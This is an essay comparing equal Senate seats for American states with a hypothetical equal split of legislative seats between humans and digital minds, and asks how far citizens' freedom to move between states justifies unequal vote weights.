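# Equal Representation for States and for Kinds of Mind: Does Freedom to Move Make the Difference?

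## Equal seats for unequal groups, by place and by kind

Equal-unit representation gives every member unit of a polity the same number of seats or votes, whatever its population. Federations use it most, usually in only one chamber of the legislature, with seats in the other based on population. The best-known case is the United States Senate, to which each of the fifty states elects two senators under a bargain that the large and small states struck at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 to keep it from collapsing. Most Swiss cantons likewise send two members each to the upper house in Bern. States and cantons are territorial units, meaning that their members are the people who live in a place.

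The rule could give equal seats to kinds as well as places. A kind is a group defined by what its members are or how they came to exist, such as biological humans or minds that run on computers. If a small human population one day shared a polity with a far larger population of digital minds, giving each kind half the seats would protect the humans roughly as two senators protect Wyoming. But a Californian who wants Wyoming's greater share of representation can move there, while nobody can move freely between being human and being digital. How much of the case for equal seats depends on that freedom to move? Lawyers and political scientists have written a great deal about equal seats for places, and philosophers have written a fair amount about the political claims of digital minds, but very little work connects the two.

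### What equal seats do to a single vote

The distortion has a simple measure. A unit's per-head weight is its share of the seats divided by its share of the population, so that the average over the whole population is 1. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), California had 39,355,309 residents in July 2025 and the whole country 341.8 million. The same set of estimates gives Wyoming 588,753. California therefore has 2 percent of the senators for 11.5 percent of the people, a weight of 0.17. Wyoming has 2 percent of the senators for 0.17 percent of the people, a weight of 11.6. One resident of Wyoming counts for as much in the Senate as 67 Californians. (The national total includes the District of Columbia, which elects no senators. Leaving it out changes neither weight at this precision.)

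On the 2025 estimates, the four most populous states hold just over a third of the population and elect 8 of the 100 senators. The 26 least populous states hold about 17.5 percent and elect 52, a majority.

All this departs from one person, one vote, the rule that every voter's ballot should carry equal weight, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied to both houses of every state legislature in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage, and gives one person, one vote as the merely formal version of that equality. Anyone who defends a departure from even this formal equality owes the underweighted voters an explanation, because extra weight for some always means less for others. The units' weights, each multiplied by the unit's share of the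 population, add up to exactly 1, so whatever Wyoming gains above the average, people elsewhere lose.

In a 2018 blog post, *More on the Unprincipled Nature of the Senate*, Richard Primus imagines a senate in which the voters whose surnames begin with each letter of the alphabet elect two members. The Qs and Xs would be far better able to defend their interests, but this wouldn't justify the scheme, because they are not an interest group with any claim to resist ordinary majorities. They would share a wish to keep their extra seats, but so would any overweighted group, so that wish can't be the justification. Primus accepts that some legislature could have a good reason to depart from one person, one vote, but he argues that the usual reasons don't fit the actual American states.

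Some groups might have a claim to equal seats because they are persistent minorities. A persistent minority loses nearly every vote because the same majority always opposes it. One of the standard arguments for majority rule fails for such a group. The Rae–Taylor theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, shows that majority rule gives each person the highest expected utility if each is equally likely to favour either of two options. The argument assumes that people can't tell beforehand how often they will be on the losing side, but members of a persistent minority can.

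### Digital minds as a future majority

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally. It is an upload if someone made it by copying the structure of a particular human brain, and a digital-born mind if it was never a biological human. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use a narrower definition that includes only computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether AI systems or brain simulations. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a future AI could have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and so be a full political person, without feeling anything. Defining digital minds by their interests leaves room for both views.

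No AI system has a vote today. Researchers dispute the moral status of current systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1 percent for the chance that any system had subjective experience in 2024. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites an argument by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that some existing systems have wellbeing even without consciousness.

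*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the main case for thinking about votes for digital minds in advance. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its economic output pays for it. The digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as human populations would in several centuries, and could come to vastly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds have at least the same moral status as humans, ordinary democratic principles entitle them, as an enormous supermajority, to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

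Nobody knows whether or when this will happen. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimates of the chance that someone creates a digital mind were 20 percent by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100. Assuming the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. The number of digital minds could be higher or lower than a billion, since their individual capacities for welfare may differ from ours. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. The respondents also thought machine-learning systems were more likely than brain simulations to come first, which would make the early digital population mostly digital-born.

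Equal seats for humans and digital minds would fix the human share at one half, however many copies anyone made. With 99 digital minds to each human, a human would have 50 times the average weight per head, and a digital mind just over 0.5 times. With 999 to each human, the human's weight would rise to 500 times the average, while the digital mind's would still be just over 0.5. With only two groups, a member of the larger one always has at least half the average weight, which is more than a Californian has now in the Senate, but the weight of a member of the smaller group can grow without limit.

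Equal seats also give each group more power to block laws when there are two groups instead of fifty. No state can block the other forty-nine with its two votes. But if humans and digital minds each hold half the seats and vote as blocs, they have a mutual veto, meaning nothing passes unless both groups agree. Humans could then block new laws they dislike, but they could also keep existing laws that the digital population, which may be nearly everybody, wants to change.

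Shulman and Bostrom do not propose equal seats; that remedy is an extrapolation from their argument. They ask for institutions that could protect humans indefinitely in a world where machines outnumber and outpace them. One adjustment they mention is making people who duplicate themselves share their voting power with the copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later work, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, either one-person-one-vote democracy has to change or the law has to regulate the production.

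Shulman and Bostrom are also uneasy about privileges for humans. They ask whether discrimination between humans and digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they suggest two principles as a test. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, regardless of what they run on and regardless of how they came into existence. Those two features are what separate one kind from another. The principles don't settle how to allocate seats, because beings with equal status can still be treated unequally. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them. But on these principles, a heavier human vote needs some reason beyond "we are human and they are not".

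Giving each kind half the seats has a further attraction, unrelated to protecting humans, because it divides the chamber without a count of persons. One person, one vote requires that count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can split into duplicates and merge them again, and they ask how many votes it should have. The difficulty may arise even without deliberate splitting. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes the philosopher David Chalmers's concern that a single widely deployed model may be many moral patients rather than one. Someone would still have to draw up an electoral roll for the digital half, however, and the weight of each digital vote can't be known without knowing how many digital minds there are.

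### Who can cross, and what stays the same

Any system of units needs a membership rule, the test that decides which unit a person or mind counts in. For American states the test is residence. That makes a state an open unit, one that people can ordinarily choose to join or leave by moving. For kinds the test is what a mind runs on or where it came from, and no ordinary choice changes either. People may not even agree on which systems have a mind to classify. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) expect that disputes over whether particular AI systems are conscious could be deep and difficult to resolve.

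Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether, if humans and artificial persons lived under separate constitutions, a human could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution, and vice versa. They leave the question unanswered. Uploading might let a human become an artificial person, but only if the upload is the same person whose brain it copies. Bostrom and Shulman accept that it is, while others deny it.

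Individuals' freedom to move between units is separate from the stability of the units themselves, in their borders, number and relative size. The American states are fairly stable in all three. There have been fifty since 1959, their borders hardly move, and their relative sizes change slowly. California had 67.1 times Wyoming's population in July 2024 and 66.8 times a year later. By contrast, a population that grows by copying might double between two elections.

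So the states are open and fairly steady, while humans and digital minds are closed and could be very unsteady. Someone who finds equal seats tolerable in one case and troubling in the other can't tell from these two cases alone which difference is responsible. The other two combinations, open but unsteady and closed but steady, help to show the effect of each difference separately.

| | The units stay much the same | The units change |
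|---|---|---|
| **Individuals can cross** | The fifty American states | Alabama's counties, under a 1962 plan for one state senator each |
| **Individuals cannot cross** | Primus's alphabetical senate, with surname at birth as the test | Biological humans and digital-born minds |

Alabama's counties are at least as open as the states, since moving to the next county is easier than moving to another state. But the U.S. Supreme Court regards counties as instruments of the state, which can change their number and territory as it likes. Openness can also make their relative sizes less stable, because people are free to move between them. The relative sizes of two closed kinds of mind change only through births, deaths and the making or deleting of minds.

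In the alphabetical senate Primus describes, people can switch groups by changing their surname. If the senate used surnames at birth, the groups would be closed. The twenty-six letters would stay the same, and the number of people in each group would change only slowly. This would still be a silly way to elect a senate, which is some evidence that a group can be closed and stable and still have no claim to extra seats.

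Steadiness mostly affects how far a fair bargain can drift from its original terms. Openness seems to affect the case for equal seats in two opposite ways. Where people can move between groups, a voter with a light vote can move to get a heavier one, which may make unequal weight easier to accept. But people also have less need of extra seats to protect them if they can leave a losing group, or if their opponents may move in and become their neighbours. Closure may make protection more necessary and unequal weight harder to accept. A human among digital minds could not escape a permanent majority, so the need for protection could be acute. But a digital mind whose vote weighed a ninety-ninth of a human's could not escape that either, and would bear it because of what it is. If both effects are real, unequal weight is easiest to accept where people need it least, and it is unclear whether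 equal seats for kinds could ever be needed and acceptable at once.

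## How people join and leave a state, and how often they do

An American state has almost no say in who joins it. The Constitution determines who is a member, and the U.S. Supreme Court has stopped states from making newcomers wait long for the benefits of membership. The states are therefore very open in law, but how open they are in practice depends on whether people can afford to move and have a reason to.

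### The law of membership

The membership rule comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868. Its first section, reprinted by the history site Digital History, makes everyone born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to its jurisdiction, a citizen of the country and of the state where they reside. An American who settles in another state changes state citizenship without needing either state's permission. A foreigner who settles in Wyoming, however, must first become a U.S. citizen to become a citizen of the state, and the federal government controls that process.

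Joining a state would mean less if the state could treat newcomers worse than other residents. In 1992 California limited welfare for families in their first year there to what their previous state would have paid, so a family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. The U.S. Supreme Court held the limit unconstitutional by seven votes to two in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999). Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the right to travel includes the right of people who settle in a state to be treated the same as its other citizens. He wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment equates citizenship with residence and doesn't allow degrees of citizenship based on how long someone has lived in a state, and that states "do not have any right to select their citizens". In 1996 Congress had approved limits like California's, but the Court held that Congress can't authorize a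 state to violate the amendment.

Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justice Thomas. He argued that a state needs some objective way to tell whether a newcomer means to stay, and pointed out that the Court had let states impose a year's wait for in-state tuition or a divorce. But he agreed that Americans can choose to become citizens of any state by genuinely living there, and none of the nine justices thought a state could refuse them.

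The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled on residence requirements for voting a generation earlier. James Blumstein moved to Nashville in June 1970 to teach law, tried to register to vote on July 1, and learned that Tennessee required a year's residence in the state and three months' in the county. Tennessee's lawyer told the Court at oral argument that 33 states required at least a year. *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972) ended such requirements. A long wait denies people the vote because they have recently used their right to travel, so the Court required Tennessee to show that the wait was necessary to a compelling interest.

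Tennessee said it feared "colonization", meaning outsiders swinging an election by swearing falsely that they live in the state. The Court agreed that a state may prevent this. But someone willing to lie about living in Tennessee will also lie about how long they have lived there, so the wait mostly obstructs honest people. Officials could check new voters against the rolls of their former states, and 30 days seemed ample time for that. Tennessee also wanted voters who knew the issues and shared the community's interests. The Court replied that many long-time residents don't know the issues, and that a state may not deny people the vote because of how they might vote.

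States could sometimes require a wait longer than 30 days. Justice Blackmun, who concurred in the result, asked what would become of waits of 35, 45 or 75 days, and in 1973 the Court let Arizona keep a 50-day wait. A year is far too long, however. In *HB 1289*, testimony from the North Dakota secretary of state's office, Silrum told legislators in 2021 that a bill to restore a one-year wait would violate the Fourteenth Amendment.

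A state can still require real residence. Under Tennessee's ordinary test, a resident had to intend to stay indefinitely and show some outward sign of it, such as a home, a job or a driver's license. The Court did not object to this test, and said that a residence requirement may be necessary to preserve the basic idea of a political community. The same test applies to leaving, so someone who settles elsewhere may no longer be a resident of the old state and can lose the right to vote there.

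### How many people move

Few people use their freedom to move between states in any one year. In 2024, 7.16 million people, or 2.1 percent of the population aged one and over, were living in a different state from the year before, according to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?*, which uses the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The University of Arizona's *Which States Are Americans Choosing in 2024?* (2026) uses the same survey and reports a slightly lower total for 2024, 7.13 million, down from 8.23 million in 2022. Part of that fall is the end of a temporary surge. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Revisiting the Pandemic-Era Domestic Migration Surge* (2026) found in tax records that moves between states jumped in 2020 and stayed high through 2022, in every age and income group.

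The longer trend is also downward. A footnote in *Dunn* gives an average of 3.3 percent a year between 1947 and 1970, so the rate has dropped by roughly a third, though the two figures come from different surveys. The share of people who moved at all, even across town, fell from 20.2 percent in 1948 to 11.2 percent in 2016, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States Mover Rate at a New Record Low* (2017). For 2024, Business Report's *Stuck in place* (2025) gives 7.8 percent and CRE Daily's *Mobility Decline Reaches Historic Low In 2024* gives 11 percent, probably because they use different surveys.

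Economists have several explanations for the fall in interstate moves since the 1980s. Molloy, Smith and Wozniak, in *Declining Migration Within the U.S.*, connect it to a fall in job changes. Workers seem to gain less from switching employers than they once did, so fewer have a reason to relocate. Demographic change is not the main cause. *Understanding the Long-Run Decline in Interstate Migration* instead argues that an occupation's pay now depends less on where the worker lives, and that people can find out more about a place before they move there. These changes could explain at least a third of the decline since 1991, and possibly all of it. Housing may matter too. *The Determinants of Declining Internal Migration*, which uses 23 years of tax data, finds that people move less to places where homes are expensive. Molloy and Smith consider the reasons for the decline still uncertain.

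How open the states are depends on which of these explanations is right. If Americans stay where they are because they have little to gain by leaving, the states are as open as ever. If they stay because they can't afford a home where they would rather live, many people are in practice unable to move to some states, even though the law allows it.

Homeowners and older people move least. Renters made up 61 percent of movers in 2024, according to CRE Daily, although only about a third of American households rent. More than half of U.S. residents live in the state where they were born, and the share ranges from about a quarter in Nevada to roughly three-quarters in Louisiana. Even so, Molloy, Smith and Wozniak found in *Internal Migration in the United States* that Americans still moved within their country more than people in most other developed countries did.

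Turnover differs greatly between states. In 2024, newcomers from other states made up 4.4 percent of Wyoming's population, the highest share of any state, and 1 percent of California's, the lowest. USAFacts' *What states are people in moving to and from?* gives about 25,500 arrivals and 20,200 departures for Wyoming, and the University of Arizona gives 406,873 arrivals and 661,205 departures for California. The Wyoming figures come from a survey, which is less reliable for such a small state. They imply a net gain of 5,300 people, while Lovell Chronicle's *Wyoming population expanded at a measured pace in 2025* reports an estimate of only 1,781 for 2024.

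Only about 2,000 Californians, or one in 20,000, moved to Wyoming, where a Senate vote weighs most, while 77,200 moved to Texas, where it weighs only slightly more than in California. Evidence from the California welfare cases also suggests that few people would move for a heavier vote, since few seem to move even for cash. The trial judge noted that benefit levels had little, if any, effect on where poor people chose to live, although a family of two could get $456 a month in California and only $275 in neighboring Arizona.

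### Moving for political weight

Some people have still moved for political reasons. The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 let the settlers of Kansas decide whether to allow slavery, which gave both sides a reason to send settlers. Glassman, in *Vote with your feet, or someone else's*, describes how the New England Emigrant Aid Company and similar societies paid for opponents of slavery to go, while "Border Ruffians" came from Missouri to support slavery. Many of the Missourians voted and went home. In March 1855 more than 6,000 people voted for a territorial legislature, although a census had just found only about 2,900 eligible voters. *Dunn* allows a state to prevent this kind of colonization.

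The people who stayed had a more lasting effect. Kansas had over 100,000 inhabitants by 1860 and, after years of armed conflict, joined the Union as a free state in 1861. Glassman calls the paid migration reasonably successful. He thinks it was comparatively easy to organize, because many easterners were already considering moving west and cared intensely about slavery.

The Free State Project has had less success. It set out in 2001 to bring 20,000 libertarians to one small state, and chose New Hampshire. By 2016 it had 20,000 pledges, but only several thousand signers have moved. Some have won seats in the state's 400-member lower house. Glassman judges that the project largely failed, because it aimed to dominate the state's politics.

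Commentators have suggested that Democrats do the same to win Senate seats. Durning (2010), in *A Representative Senate?*, noted that two recent Senate races in Alaska were decided by only 3,953 and 9,349 votes, and fantasized about sending 10,000 voters there from northern California. Wyoming would need many more, since the margins there were 77,500 in 2006 and 129,000 in 2008. Lane (2020), in *Move to get more bang for your vote*, also suggested that Democrats might gain power by moving. Glassman considers a proposal to send 200,000 Californians to Wyoming, which would add about a third to its current population. He estimates the cost at $2 billion, assuming $10,000 per person, and expects that it won't happen.

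Ordinary migration has probably changed more elections than any of these plans. Lane says newcomers from Democratic states did much to turn Colorado from red to blue. From 2010 to 2016, Colorado took in over 100,000 more people from Illinois, New York and California than it lost to them. *Map reveals where Americans are leaving blue for red states* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that MovingPlace, a marketplace for moving companies, recorded 252,166 moves from Democratic-leaning to Republican-leaning states from January to August 2026, 86,626 more than in the other direction. These records don't show how the movers vote. Florida and Texas accounted for more than half of the Republican-leaning states' net gain, and both are among the states with the least Senate representation per resident.

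A large employer could also change a small state's electorate. Schleicher, in *Vermont Is a Constitutional Problem* (2019), imagines Amazon putting its planned second headquarters, with 50,000 employees, in Burlington. Those employees would have equaled almost 10 percent of Vermont's voting-age population. Schleicher argues that Amazon would have had enormous influence through its employees' votes and its ability to threaten to leave, though it would have gained no formal power over the state's two senators.

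The most detailed estimates of what planned relocation could achieve are for presidential elections. Rotman Insights Hub's *The easiest way to swing a U.S. election?* describes a model by Andre Cire of the University of Toronto, Tallys Yunes of the University of Miami and their colleagues. They combined past results with polls for the 2024 election to estimate the effect of moving 10,000 to 250,000 partisans to swing states. Moving 100,000 Democrats would have raised their party's chance of winning by 2.5 to 5.7 percent, and moving 100,000 Republicans would have raised theirs by 4 to 9 percent.

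The effect on a single state could be much larger. Kamala Harris won New Hampshire by just under 23,000 votes. (The Rotman article mistakenly gives the state to Donald Trump.) In the model, 35,000 Republicans moving in from Massachusetts raise the Republican candidate's chance of winning from about 25 percent to 73 percent. This apparently refers to winning New Hampshire, not the national election. None of them would have to move more than 33 miles. Moving from Lowell, Massachusetts, to Nashua, New Hampshire, cost between $2,081 and $2,542, less than the $3,300 or more that over 200,000 people had each already given to that year's presidential campaigns.

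Some of this carries over to a senate. The candidate with the most votes in a state wins the seat, so a few thousand movers can decide a close race. Small states are better targets than in a presidential election, because they have few presidential electors but as many senators as any other state. But the model's national odds don't apply, since they depend on the 2024 polls and the Electoral College. A state's two senators serve six-year terms and normally face election in different years, so a group that wanted both seats would have to stay for years or keep coming back.

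The residence test is another obstacle. Under a test like Tennessee's, people who plan to go home after the election have no right to vote in the state, because they do not intend to stay. Yunes suggests that someone living near a state border might move across it for a month and keep the same job, but this rule would exclude them if they planned to move back. People who want to change a state's politics lawfully have to make their homes there, which costs far more than renting for a month.

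### What stays fixed and what doesn't

States' borders and number are much harder to change than their populations. Under Article IV, section 3 of the Constitution, Congress can admit new states, but it can't form one inside an existing state, or merge two states, without the consent of the legislatures concerned. The last state to split from another was West Virginia, in 1863. Durning discusses a proposal by the writer Michael Lind for the large states to divide until there are about 75 states. California's governor and legislature would have to agree to break up the state, and a Senate dominated by small states would have to admit the new ones. Wyoming might try to divide too. A constitutional amendment can't easily end equal seats either, because under Article V no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

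The number of states was much less stable before 1959. The original thirteen each had 7.7 percent of the Senate, and each state now has 2 percent. An ordinary majority in Congress can admit a state, so the number of states has always been partly a political choice. In 1889, for example, Congress divided Dakota Territory into two states, which gave its residents four senators instead of two. A chamber split equally between humans and digital minds could face a similar choice. If uploads won recognition as a separate kind with equal seats, the human share would fall from a half to a third even if the number of humans stayed the same.

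The states' relative populations change a great deal over decades. *Chasing Opportunity* (2026), which covers 52 years, describes the differences in growth between states as large and persistent. In 1790, Virginia, the most populous state, had almost 13 times as many people as Delaware, the least populous. Today's ratio, between California and Wyoming, is about five times as large. Texas gained 2.1 million people between 2020 and 2024 (Texas Tribune, 2026), more than three times the population of Wyoming.

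A state's population rank can also change a lot. In 1950 Nevada was the least populous state, with 160,083 people, and each resident had nearly 20 times the average weight in the Senate. Its borders and its two seats have not changed since, but it now has about 3.3 million people, each with about twice the average weight.

Even a state whose population hardly changes can have a very different set of residents after a few years. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 563,626 people in Wyoming in 2010 and 576,851 in 2020, and estimates that the population grew by another 2.1 percent by July 2025. But if people kept moving at the 2024 rates, about 255,000 would arrive from other states over ten years and about 200,000 would leave. Some people would be counted in both figures, but many of Wyoming's voters would still be new, and the state would have no power to keep them out.

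## Does the freedom to move excuse unequal votes?

A Californian's Senate vote has one sixty-seventh the weight of a Wyoming resident's, but the Californian can move to Wyoming, and Wyoming can't refuse her. This may seem to make the inequality less objectionable, for several reasons. Perhaps she has no complaint because she could leave. Perhaps the rule is fair in advance, since anyone may spend part of their life in a large or a small state. Or perhaps newcomers erode any advantage a small state has. These arguments are mostly implicit in the debate over the Senate, so anyone who wants to test them has to spell them out first.

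### The voter who could leave

The simplest argument is that people who live where votes count for less have chosen to. A Californian can find out how much a vote counts in Wyoming, and no law stops her from moving there. If she stays because she prefers her job, her friends and the Pacific to a vote that counts for more, then on this argument she has traded voting power for those things and shouldn't complain about having less of it.

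In an article for Sightline, Durning half-jokingly follows this advice. A lawyer friend told him that Alaska requires only that new voters have lived there for 30 days and intend to stay, and that Wyoming sets no minimum period. Durning suggests that people from populous states volunteer to live in Jackson Hole for a term, and offers to lead the first group for a small stipend. The suggestion is funny because hardly anyone would move to gain a more powerful vote.

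The law charges nothing for changing states, but moving is expensive. At the $10,000 a person that Glassman assumes, a couple with two children would pay $40,000, and they might also lose their jobs and live too far away to look after their parents. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Virginia's poll tax in 1966, and in a later case it listed wealth among the "extraneous" conditions that can't bar anyone from the ballot. The cost of moving isn't quite a poll tax, because the Californian still has a vote of some weight and the state doesn't get the money. But both give a voting advantage to people who can afford to pay.

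Subsidies could remove that objection, but they couldn't change the fact that only a few people can take the advice. Imagine two states with equal seats, one with 10 people and the other with 90. A vote in the small state has a weight of 5. If 10 people move there from the large state, the weight falls to 2.5. If 40 move, the two states are the same size and every vote has a weight of 1, so the movers don't get the extra weight they came for. "Move if you don't like it" may be good advice for any one Californian, but it can't be good advice for all of them. For every American state to have the average weight, each would need about 6.8 million people, so some 32.5 million Californians would have to leave. Equal seats would then match population, leaving no unequal votes to excuse.

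Rieger, in *Why should moving to a different state change the power of your political voice?*, uses the freedom to move as an argument against unequal votes. The easier it is to move, the clearer it is that a vote's weight has nothing to do with the voter. He asks what makes residents of Delaware, Wyoming or Rhode Island wiser on national issues. Someone who moves from Los Angeles to Cheyenne knows no more about foreign policy the day after she arrives, yet her vote for the Senate counts 67 times as much.

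Freedom to move helps the case for equal representation of states in one respect. A Californian's vote would count for more if she moved to a less populous state, so its lower weight in California implies no judgment of her. Giving someone's vote less weight because they are digital would look much more like a ranking of persons.

### Fair over a lifetime

Because some people move, comparing voters over their whole lives might be fairer than comparing them on a single election day. A newborn doesn't know where she will live at forty. If she might well spend time in both a large state and a small one, she could accept a rule that favors the small one.

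The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed a theory of this kind of agreement in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they work out what share of a group should have to agree before the group can act. A person choosing the rule considers both the harm she expects from decisions other people make against her interests and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the required share rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can veto anything. The time and effort increase with the required share, very steeply near unanimity, because the others then need each person's consent and anyone can hold out for a better deal. She picks the share at which the total of the two is lowest. If the decisions could strip her of property or basic rights, she may want nearly everyone to have to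 agree.

People with different interests might still want different rules. Buchanan and Tullock answer that people choosing a constitution don't know which side they will be on in future votes, so each has reason to choose a rule that would serve her in many positions. They think this uncertainty is enough to produce unanimous agreement. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, but he asked people to set aside facts they know about themselves, while Buchanan and Tullock rely on uncertainty people really have. Freedom to move could add to that uncertainty by making it harder to predict which state a person will live in.

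However, their cost curves apply only to rules under which the members of the deciding group "are not specifically identifiable". They treat the appointment of a dictator as a separate case, since anyone who expects to be the dictator expects no harm from it. Equal seats fall somewhere in between, because the rule doesn't name individuals but everyone knows which states are small. A woman who is sure that she will always live in California can predict that her vote will always be underweighted. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that people are uncertain about where they will live, which depends on how much they move.

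An invented example shows how much movement can offset unequal votes. Two states have the same number of seats, and the small one holds 10 percent of the people. The weights are 5 in the small state and 0.556 in the large one, a ratio of 9. Each year 3 percent of people in the small state move to the large one, close to the rate at which people left Wyoming in 2024, and 0.333 percent of people in the large state move to the small one. The two flows are equal, so the populations stay constant.

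Let k be the sum of the two rates, 0.0333 a year. Someone born in the large state has no chance of being in the small one on the first day, and the chance then climbs towards 10 percent. Over T years, she can expect to spend this fraction of her time in the small state:

0.1 × (1 − (1 − e^(−kT))/(kT))

Over 60 years the fraction is 0.057, or just under three and a half years. Her lifetime average weight is then 0.057 × 5 + 0.943 × 0.556, or about 0.81. Someone born in the small state spends about 29 of the 60 years there and has an average weight of about 2.73. The ratio between the two averages is 3.4, far below 9 but still large.

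A shorter formula gives both results. A person's average weight over her lifetime is 1 + (starting weight − 1) × (1 − e^(−kT))/(kT). With these numbers the multiplier (1 − e^(−kT))/(kT) is 0.43, so sixty years of movement removes a little over half of each person's initial advantage or disadvantage.

| Share leaving the small state each year | Share leaving the large state each year | Average weight, born in the large state | Average weight, born in the small state | Ratio |
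|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.556 | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5% | 0.167% | 0.72 | 3.53 | 4.9 |
| 3% | 0.333% | 0.81 | 2.73 | 3.4 |
| 6% | 0.667% | 0.89 | 1.98 | 2.2 |

With unlimited time, any steady two-way movement brings both averages to 1. If nobody crosses, the ratio stays at 9 however long people live. Some digital minds might live for a very long time, but without crossing, an extra thousand years of life would not even out the weights of humans and digital minds.

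The result depends on people moving in both directions. If they only moved from the small state to the large one, nobody born in the large state would ever have a heavy vote. If they only moved the other way, the small state would fill up and the vote weights would change. Uploading may work in only one direction, so it could fail this condition.

The movers must also be typical of everyone. Suppose that a third of the people in each state move at three times the rate and the rest never move, so the flows between states stay the same. The lifetime ratio falls to 1.8 among the movers but is still 9 for everyone else, so most people get nothing from the averaging. The United States probably fits this pattern to some extent, since more than half of its residents live in the state where they were born.

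Having fifty states makes things worse for a Californian, because most people who leave California don't move to the smallest states. If 2024 migration rates lasted for sixty years, someone who started in California could expect to spend about 18 days of that time in Wyoming, counting only direct moves. She might also spend time in other small states, but she is more likely to move to Texas, where her vote would count for almost as little.

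Someone who knew nothing about her future might not choose equal seats. Goodman (2022), in *Constitutional Revolution*, asks readers to imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil, not knowing whether they will live in a large or small state, in the city or the country, or which party they will support. Goodman thinks that anyone who puts equity first would "emphatically" reject the present Congress. This is asserted more than argued, but a simple calculation supports it. With equal seats, a person who is equally likely to be anyone in the two-state example has a 10 percent chance of a weight of 5 and a 90 percent chance of 0.556. Her expected weight is 1, as it would be under any other division of the seats, but with seats based on population she would get a weight of 1 for certain. So someone who doesn't mind risk would have no reason to prefer equal seats, and a cautious person would have a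 reason to avoid them.

Uncertainty can therefore weaken an objection to equal seats, but it is not a reason to adopt them. The reason has to be a benefit of giving the small state extra weight, such as sparing it a loss much greater than anything the large state gives up.

Fishkin (2012), in *Weightless Votes*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the weight of one person's vote matters enough to be worth averaging. He considers six things that "weight" might mean. One is the chance of casting the deciding vote, but this depends much more on how close the election is than on how many people vote. In the 2000 presidential election, a vote in Florida was far more likely to be decisive than one in populous California or sparsely populated Alaska, because neither of those states was close. Another is the chance of being on the winning side, but the way to raise that for most people is to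 pack like-minded voters into the same districts. Fishkin concludes that individuals have no coherent interest in the weight of their votes, and that one person, one vote instead protects the power of groups. It stops a few people in rural Tennessee from electing as many representatives as a much larger number in Memphis.

If Fishkin is right, the lifetime calculation misses much of what is wrong with unequal seats. Californians as a group have 2 percent of the Senate every year, however often individuals come and go. A woman who had a heavy vote in Wyoming in her twenties can't use it in her forties, when the Senate is voting on something that matters to California. But per-head weight can also measure how strong a group is for its size, rather than the power of a single ballot. The lifetime average then shows how evenly people share the time spent in strong and weak groups. Belonging to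 a weak group for ten years is surely easier to accept than belonging to it for life, so movement can help by spreading the burden, even though it doesn't change which group loses the vote.

### Newcomers and the size of the advantage

If extra voting weight were valuable enough, people would move to the states that offer it until votes there weighed no more than votes elsewhere. Economists would call this arbitrage, in which traders buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, pushing the two prices together. Nevada, where the weight of a vote has fallen so far since 1950, seems to be an example.

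Nevada is unusual, though. The population gap between the largest and smallest states has grown since 1790, and Orts (2018), in *Senate Democracy*, judges that the Senate now represents citizens more unequally than ever. Free movement hasn't closed the gap in more than two centuries because people, including Nevada's newcomers, move for work, family and housing rather than for heavier votes.

New arrivals also dilute a state's voting advantage only if they outnumber the people leaving by enough to make the state grow faster than the country. Most of the people who moved to Wyoming in 2024 replaced others who had left. Even if the state gained 5,300 people a year from migration for sixty years and the rest of the country didn't grow, the weight of a Wyoming vote would fall only from 11.6 to about 7.5.

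Movement can even increase the advantage, as it did in Alabama. After 1901, the state's legislature went sixty years without substantially redistributing its seats. Over that period, the population grew from 1.8 million to 3.2 million, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Reynolds v. Sims*. Nearly all of the growth was in urban counties. Many rural counties shrank, and the votes of people who stayed there counted for more because their neighbors had left. By 1960, Lowndes County had one state senator for 15,417 people, while a district made up of Lauderdale and Limestone counties had one for 98,135.

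The extra weight of Wyoming's voters would matter little if they were a fair sample of the country, because they would vote as the country would. High turnover could conceivably produce such a sample, but people don't choose where to live at random, and those who stay aren't typical either. Goodman, who worries that Congress overrepresents rural interests, reports that in 2018 the rural population was 78 percent white and the urban population 57 percent. Rural Americans and residents of small states are overlapping groups, but not the same one. In January 2021 the Senate had fifty members on each side, but the Democratic side represented 41 million more people, according to the history blog Boston 1775 (2021). A single Senate can't prove a lasting bias, but this difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that small states are representative of the nation.

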